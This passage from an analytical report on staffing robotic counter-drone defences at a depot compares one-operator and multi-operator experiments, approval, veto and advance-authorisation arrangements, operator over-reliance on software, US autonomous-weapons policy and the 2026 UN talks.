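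Sharing robots also caused confusion. Pairs who shared them later deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed on the map, compared with about 16% among people with their own robots. A deleted mark does little harm in a search for victims who stay where they are. At the depot, similar confusion might send two groups of robots after one drone while another gets through.

### What a second operator adds

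Two operators rarely achieve twice as much as one. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs of spouses or friends on a simulated bomb-disposal task. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched five buildings for bombs. The others had the same six robots plus eight more that swept the ground outside for mines. Members of a pair saw the same map, could command any robot and communicated by text. The researchers compared results after 20 minutes.

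| | One person alone | A pair, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, with six robots | 5 | 7.1 |
| Robots in use, out of six | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines found, with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 |

With a second operator, teams found about two more bombs or two and a half more mines. The researchers attribute the result for bombs to task saturation, the point at which more robots no longer help. There were only five buildings to search, so an extra robot made little difference. They attribute the result for mines to task diffusion, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less useful as people go on. Most mines lay near building entrances, where people found them early, and the rest were scattered and mattered less.

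Both limits could apply at the depot. If the defenders have interceptors for only eight groups, operators who can make 12 decisions won't stop more than eight. Once the operators have dealt with the drones heading for the fuel tanks, an extra operator may spend the next minute on a drone that is about to crash in a field.

The second person did make the work easier. In the version with mines, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt 27% less time pressure. Three quarters of the people who worked alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their success as satisfactory or better. Counts of bombs and mines don't measure this spare capacity, which operators need when something unexpected happens.

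Many pairs specialised without being told to. The member who found more mines averaged 26, and the other averaged four. The more unequally a pair divided the mine-sweeping robots, the more mines it found. This correlation was very strong (0.89), but it comes from about eight pairs, and specialising in bombs had no such effect. The two jobs also suited specialists because the mine-sweepers could work alone for much longer than the bomb-sniffers, whereas the four sides of a single depot differ much less from one another.

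Whetten and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the value of spare capacity. In their model, a robot improves steadily while an operator attends to it and gets steadily worse when left alone. An operator with free time can return to a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. The simulated operators achieved the most when they left half their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after the model deducted 20% for communication.

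Two people predictably did better with the same ten robots, since they had twice as much attention to divide among them. More interestingly, their advantage remained after the 20% deduction. The researchers caution that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions, so half isn't a general rule for staffing.

### Lending robots and lending attention

*Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) describes a system in which each operator has a group of robots, while other robots form a chain that carries messages between the operators. An operator who needs more robots sends a request along the chain. If the other operator agrees, some of that operator's robots travel along the chain and join the group that needs them.

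Miyauchi tested the system with 52 people, who saw only their own surroundings. When they could lend robots, they switched between working separately and together as the situation required. The swarm used less energy, but participants reported a slightly higher workload. In simulations, the system worked with up to six operators and 144 robots.

This would suit the depot if the northern operator ran out of robots. It wouldn't help with the three late decisions in the uneven attack, because there the northern operator is short of time. Requesting robots would take up more of that time, and the eastern operator would have to decide which ones to give up. The software could request and choose the robots itself, but then someone would have to notice if it left too few at the eastern fence.

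### Who sees the whole attack

If each operator covers one side, each may fully understand their quarter of the attack while nobody notices that, for example, the northern drones are a feint. Operators who share a queue see threats from all sides, but only one at a time. The sensing specialist sees the most but has the least time to think about it. The unit therefore needs a supervisor to track the whole attack, send the floating operators where they are needed and decide which threats can wait.

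A floating operator could do this during a quiet watch, but once the attack begins, the floating operators are busy in the north and stop watching everything else. A supervisor who keeps track of the overall situation throughout the attack would be a seventh person.

Operators can easily lose track of threats that cross from one side to another. Suppose the northern operator has spent 15 seconds on a group when it turns towards the eastern fence. If the eastern operator starts again, the group takes 35 seconds of operator time instead of 20. The northern operator could finish the decision in five more seconds, but might then need robots assigned to the eastern operator. The most dangerous outcome is that each operator assumes the other is handling the group. A rule could prevent this by keeping each threat with the operator who starts on it until another operator confirms taking it over.

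A display can support such a rule. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave 24 teams of all-round operators two aids. One made a contact's symbol small and white once somebody had sent a vehicle to it, and the other listed the contacts that nobody had claimed. With both aids, the average time to deal with a contact fell from 292 seconds to 242, and the average number of messages from about 14 to five. The white symbols reduced duplicated work, but the list alone hardly did. Participants found the list most useful for spotting new or forgotten contacts, and the supervisor would need that help with a group that has crossed from north to east.

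The white symbols also hid each contact's type, so a display for the depot should mark claimed threats in some other way. The display should not show every operator everything. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simplified shared display improved a team's performance, but copies of the other members' full screens reduced it and raised workload.

Every extra operator also has to know what the others are doing. Four people form six pairs who may need to talk, and six people form 15. If each of four operators spends only two seconds a minute on each colleague, each loses six seconds. That leaves time for two 20-second decisions a minute instead of three, so together they complete eight instead of 12. Fixed sides, clear rules and a good display all reduce the time operators spend coordinating. Without them, adding people may lead to more conversation and few extra decisions.

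### From posts to people

The numbers so far are for posts, seats that somebody has to fill whenever an attack is possible. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled at all times takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The four fixed posts at the depot take about 17 people, and the six posts with floating operators take about 25.

These figures don't include time lost to leave, illness and training. If those take up a fifth of everyone's working time, each person fills a post for only 32 hours a week. Four posts then need 21 people and six need about 32, in addition to the support crew.

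Soldiers in a war may work much longer. With 12-hour shifts every day, two people can fill a post, so eight could fill four. But each would work 84 hours a week, and a planner shouldn't assume that someone on that schedule can still make a decision in 20 seconds.

Several depots could share their floating operators by remote link, much as Ukrainian pilots can already fly interceptors from another city. Three depots need about 25 people to keep two floating posts filled at each, but only between eight and nine if they share two posts. The saving disappears if the enemy attacks two depots at once. A remote operator may also take longer to understand an unfamiliar place. If reorientation took 21 seconds instead of ten, each floating operator could make only one decision in the minute, and one of the six northern groups would again get its decision too late.

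## What the operator must decide and what software may decide

The unit could reach 12 decisions in a minute by adding operators or by giving software part of each decision. Software could identify each hostile group, choose robots to stop it and plan where they should meet it, so that the sergeant only has to agree. It could also act without waiting for the sergeant. The number of operators the depot needs therefore depends partly on how much of the decision to use force the unit is willing, and allowed, to hand over to software.

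### Approval, veto and advance authorisation

Under approval, an operator must agree to each engagement, meaning an attack on one target or group of targets, before any robot fires. Under a veto, the software announces each engagement and carries it out unless an operator stops it. Under advance authorisation, an operator sets limits of place, time and target, and the software may attack anything within them.

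At the depot, if approval were required, the tablet might show three drones coming from the north, and the sergeant would tap "yes" to send six robots after them. With a veto, the same message would come with a countdown, and the robots would go when it ended unless the sergeant stopped them. With advance authorisation, the sergeant might decide at dusk that until 06:00 the robots may stop any small drone within 800 metres of the northern fence. Public accounts often leave out which arrangement a system uses. For example, they leave unclear whether the operator of Rostec's ten attack drones has to confirm the target.

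A system can also combine different levels of control. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes missile defences that an operator can override until a critical moment, when they begin to act by themselves. It also describes software that takes over some functions when the operator is overloaded, under rules the operator agreed to before the mission. Such a rule could switch the depot from approval to a veto when an attack begins, but the sergeant would then have very little time to use the veto.

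In DARPA's test at Fort Knox in October 2026, four ground robots moved and searched by themselves, but they "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", a technical adviser said, according to Tom's Hardware. The team fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, and the last robot came over a ridge to look at the result.

The test supports the idea that software can do the moving and searching while a person keeps the decision to fire. It is weak evidence about staffing, because the published account describes only one shot and doesn't mention how long the approval took. The test would have been more like the attack on the depot if a second target had appeared on another side at the same moment. DARPA plans more tests in December, with serving soldiers.

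### Five seconds instead of twenty

When an operator makes the whole decision about each group, the 12 groups need four operators, or six if each decision also takes ten seconds of reorientation. If software prepares every decision and the operator needs only five seconds to approve it, the 12 approvals take exactly 60 seconds, so one operator is enough in theory.

If the operator also needs ten seconds to reorient each time, an approval takes 15 seconds. Each operator can then complete four approvals in the minute, and the depot needs three operators. The software cuts decision time by three quarters but the number of operators only by half, because people still need as long to understand a different side.

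The single operator in the first calculation has no time to spare. If each approval took six seconds instead of five, one person could complete only ten approvals in the time available, and the depot would need two operators. It would also need two to keep each operator busy less than 70% of the time, the level at which performance dropped in the missile experiment.

If the software lists its proposals by side, with all the northern groups first and then all the eastern ones, an operator has to reorient only once per side. Two sides with three groups each take 2 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 50 seconds, so two operators can handle all four sides. But an urgent group in the west may have to wait while the operator finishes with the north.

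A veto saves no time if the operator checks every engagement, because the check takes as long as it would before an approval. Advance authorisation saves more time, because groups within the authorised limits need no decision during the attack. If nine of the 12 groups are within those limits, the operators make only three whole decisions.

| Arrangement | Groups an operator must judge | Operators needed without reorientation | Operators needed with 10 seconds of reorientation each time |
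|---|---|---|---|
| The operator makes the whole decision | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| The operator approves what software has prepared | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| The operator checks every engagement and can veto it | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Advance authorisation covers nine groups | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last row leaves out the work of setting and updating the limits, such as changing them before a friendly helicopter due at 04:00 arrives. It also leaves out anyone who watches the nine automatic engagements in case one has to be stopped.

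### The groups that nobody checks

Approval and veto differ most when there are too few operators. Suppose the depot has one operator, who needs 15 seconds per group and so can check only four of the 12 groups. Eleven of the groups are hostile, and the other is a rescue helicopter that the software has mistaken for a drone. The operator picks groups at random and judges each one correctly.

If the robots need approval to attack, they leave alone the eight groups that nobody had time to check. On average, about seven of those are hostile and get through. If the robots can attack unless someone vetoes it, they go after all 11 hostile groups, but there is a two-in-three chance that they also fire at the helicopter before anyone has looked at it.

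The software could reduce both kinds of mistake by listing the groups with the least certain classifications first. If the helicopter were among the four groups the operator checked, a veto would produce no mistakes. But this ordering fails if the software classifies the helicopter as a drone with high confidence, because the helicopter will then be near the end of the list.

If jamming cuts a robot's radio link, a robot that needs approval does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed carries on because it can't receive the order to stop. Barnes and colleagues quote a rule from the US directive of 2012 on semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. A weapon that lost its link was not to select and attack targets that an authorised person hadn't already chosen. The rule protects people the robots might hit by mistake, but it also lets an enemy disable part of the defence with a jammer.

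Earlier experiments give some support to a veto, where the software fires unless the operator stops it. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation often forgot to fire, and a veto removes the delay this causes. Santoro and Kieras's simulated naval team sent fewer warnings in time when a coordinator had to order each one. But neither result shows how many bad shots an operator would fail to stop.

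People who can veto the software's decisions can also forget to do so. Wing's delivery drones kept taking off unless a pilot paused the system, and most pilots were slow to pause it when the weather turned bad in their first trial.

### How much can a person understand in five seconds?

The sergeant can read a short message and tap a button in five seconds. But to have a reason to refuse, the sergeant would also need to know whether the group is really hostile, who or what is near it, and whether the robots sent to stop it will leave a gap elsewhere. Judging these things requires comprehension and projection as well as perception.

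The gunner outside Kyiv also has about five seconds, but he understands most of the situation before they begin because he has only one sector to watch and others have already tracked the drone. An operator at the depot who had followed the northern side all evening might be similarly prepared for drones there, but not if the next proposal was about the south.

Counting how many wrong proposals the operator stops is a better test of the operator's understanding than a record of quick approvals, which would show only when the operator tapped "yes".

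Suppose the depot comes under attack 100 times, by 12 groups each time, and the software is wrong about 5% of the groups. Of its 1,200 proposals, 60 are wrong. An operator who approves everything lets all 60 through, the same result as having no operator. The table compares this operator with two who refuse some proposals. All the percentages are invented.

| Operator | Wrong proposals stopped, out of 60 | Good proposals refused by mistake, out of 1,140 |
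|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 5 seconds, catches 10% of the errors and wrongly refuses 2% of good proposals | 6 | About 23 |
| Takes 20 seconds, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly refuses 2% of good proposals | 48 | About 23 |

The five-second operator prevents six wrong attacks and lets about 23 real threats through. That may be worthwhile if the wrong attacks would have hit helicopters and the threats would only have damaged a fence, but it would not be if the wrong attacks were on birds and the threats were heading for the fuel tanks. A unit could measure its own percentages in an exercise by planting known errors among the proposals.

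### Why people agree with software that is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting what software proposes when one should have checked it. Barnes and colleagues describe it as one half of a mismatch between trust and reliability. The other half is trusting software less than it deserves, which leads an operator to check proposals that were fine and run out of time for the rest.

Operators can easily come to rely too much on reliable software. By the earlier calculation, software that judges 95% of the groups correctly would make no mistakes in just over half of the attacks. An operator could approve every proposal for several nights without harm. Time pressure adds to the temptation, because checking one proposal leaves less time for the next.

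Short explanations of the software's suggestions may help operators. Barnes and colleagues describe a simulated convoy in which operators supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats on all sides of their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, a software assistant suggested a new route. Operators were less likely to misuse the automation when it gave brief written reasons, but unnecessary information made their performance worse.

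A choice of route is less serious than a decision to fire, and the operators at the depot would have less time to read. Still, the result suggests that a message such as "no friendly aircraft due, heading for the fuel tanks" would help more than a page of sensor readings. But the explanation comes from the same software as the proposal, so if the software has mistaken the helicopter for a drone, its reasons may also be wrong and still sound convincing.

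Barnes and colleagues think that software is well suited to filtering information and that an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because an operator who approves an attack based on filtered information can't object to something the filter has removed. The unit could give the operator at least one source the software hasn't processed, such as a live camera picture, but looking at it would take some of the five seconds.

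It might also help to have someone whose only job is to approve the use of force. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) suggests that one person could monitor the vehicles' health, another could set their goals, and a third could approve high-risk actions. An approver who doesn't have to look after robots can give the targets more attention. But the proposals would come from all four sides, so at 15 seconds each the depot would need three approvers, as well as the people doing the other two jobs.

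### The case that people are too slow

An attacker can add cheap drones faster than a defender can train operators. At 15 seconds per approval, every four extra groups that appear together require another operator, so 100 groups would require 25. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, spoke in 2021 of future swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones, according to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*. Against the jet-powered drones that leave a Ukrainian gun crew six seconds to respond, even one approval would come too late if the operator had to reorient first.

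On this view, a rule that a person must approve every shot protects nobody, because the drones reach the depot and kill the people there before approval comes. Barnes and colleagues insist that humans keep ultimate control, but they accept that human agreement may be impractical when events move quickly, especially when one person supervises many systems.

The argument is strong when there are 100 separate decisions to make or only six seconds to decide. It is weaker when there are 12 groups to approve in a minute, because three people could do that. A swarm of hundreds of drones may form only a few groups, each needing one decision. But a defender can't count on this, because the attacker can split the swarm or mix in decoys.

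Software also has to attack the right targets, and there is less evidence that it does than that it is fast. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. The survey suggests that the military might be slow to find out if its software made many mistakes. It doesn't show that the software does, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

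Supporters of faster automation can reply that software should be compared with a hurried person, which is a good reply if their error rates are similar. People also attack the wrong aircraft, as a Kuwaiti pilot did in March 2026 when he reportedly shot down three American fighters. But software's errors may follow a different pattern. A person tends to make one mistake at a time, whereas software that has misread one helicopter may misread all four in the formation and attack them within the same second.

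People can still have a part in the decision even if they are too slow to approve each shot. The sergeant can decide at dusk, when there is time to think, what the robots may attack near the northern fence.

### The case against approval without understanding

For human judgement over the use of force to mean anything, the operator must be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one and refuse for a reason. Someone who gives 12 approvals in 60 seconds, based on a picture that software has prepared, may have no reason to refuse any of them. In that case the software has made the decision, and the operator has only delayed it, made it look like a human decision, and become someone to blame.

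The argument is weak because it assumes that all the understanding has to fit into the five seconds. The gunner's example shows that it can come earlier. If a commander already knows that no friendly aircraft will fly that night and that the road to the south is closed to civilians, there is little left to find out when a small drone heads for the fuel tanks. Critics can answer that such knowledge goes out of date. The case of the rescue helicopter is dangerous because nobody expected it to be there.

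This objection also applies to advance authorisation. A sergeant who sets limits at dusk can't understand a particular target that appears at four in the morning, but can understand what kinds of object are likely to be inside the limits and what damage the robots could do there. That is enough for human judgement only if the limits are tight and the robots behave predictably. Scharre warns that a fully decentralised swarm, in which each robot reacts to its surroundings, may be harder to control because people can't necessarily predict its specific actions.

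The public may not accept the comparison between human and software errors either. Barnes and colleagues expect people to be far less forgiving, at least at first, when a computer error causes deaths than when a human makes the same mistake. An army that ignored this political problem might lose permission to use a system even if it worked better than people.

For the depot, having a person give 12 quick approvals is probably the worst compromise, because the approvals slow the defence and catch few errors. Tight limits set in advance would suit small drones in places where no friendly aircraft fly. For anything that might have people on board, the operator should make a full decision, taking 20 seconds or more. This arrangement depends on the software recognising which groups don't fit the limits, so the unit would have to test that more thoroughly than anything else.

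### What the American rules require

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It requires weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no ratio of operators to weapons.

The directive's definitions roughly match the three arrangements. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to approval. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is close to a veto. Advance authorisation resembles the directive's requirement that any autonomous weapon keep its attacks within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator, and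 stop or ask an operator if it can't.

An operator may select a specific group as well as a single target. A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a model of aircraft doesn't. The sergeant could therefore approve an attack on "the three drones now coming from the north" with one tap, but permission to attack every drone of that model would make the weapon autonomous. The staffing calculation relies on the same distinction, since one decision can cover a group only if someone has looked at it.

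Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the forces can use them. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend an occupied installation against sudden or saturation attacks, provided that they attack only equipment, not people. The depot's defence against drones seems to fit this exemption. Its defence against the ground vehicle from the south might not if the vehicle has a crew. A similar exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, so it could apply to the 48 robots if drones attacked them during the village search.

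The exemption removes only the special review, not the requirements for testing, training and human judgement. It covers only systems that an operator supervises. If 12 engagements begin at once and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to check each one, the supervisor may not be able to stop a bad one in time. The directive doesn't specify how many engagements one person may supervise, so an army could design a system that meets the definition and still assign too few people to supervise it.

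In 2021, Colonel Pelini described a rule that sounded stricter. He said the military had no authority to take people "out of the loop" and that a human had to authorise the engagement "at some point" in the decision cycle, which leaves open when the person decides. He also mentioned systems that would offer solutions to an operator or "operate within a set of parameters". But the directive then in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the same phrase about appropriate human judgement.

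The Pentagon's 2023 update therefore didn't drop a duty to approve every shot. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, noted that the central phrase hadn't changed, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". The Arms Control Association points out that neither version explains which levels of judgement are appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity. Armed forces may value the flexibility, since five seconds to decide could be appropriate against a drone but far too little against a truck.

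The policy may already have changed again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update was due by about 3 September, but two news searches found no report of it. The memorandum also places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. So a commander who sets limits for robots in advance would remain answerable for what they attack.

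The Pentagon's targeting guidance anticipates more automation. A version approved in April 2026 says that a person now initiates each action, and it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says future wars may require completely autonomous systems and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. These passages come from a chapter on the future, so they don't by themselves authorise anyone to use such a system now. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

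On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone equipment to units faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, but doesn't change the rules for using it in operations. The memo also states that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on having the right people and training.

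### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the countries in a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work for two more years on an international instrument. A group of government experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

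Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on rules that could limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Support is wider elsewhere in the UN, where 163 states backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument.

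The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on all others. Under these rules, robots that only stopped incoming drones, within tight limits, would probably be restricted rather than banned. Robots that decided on their own to fire at the soldiers behind the drones would be illegal, no matter how many operators supervised them.
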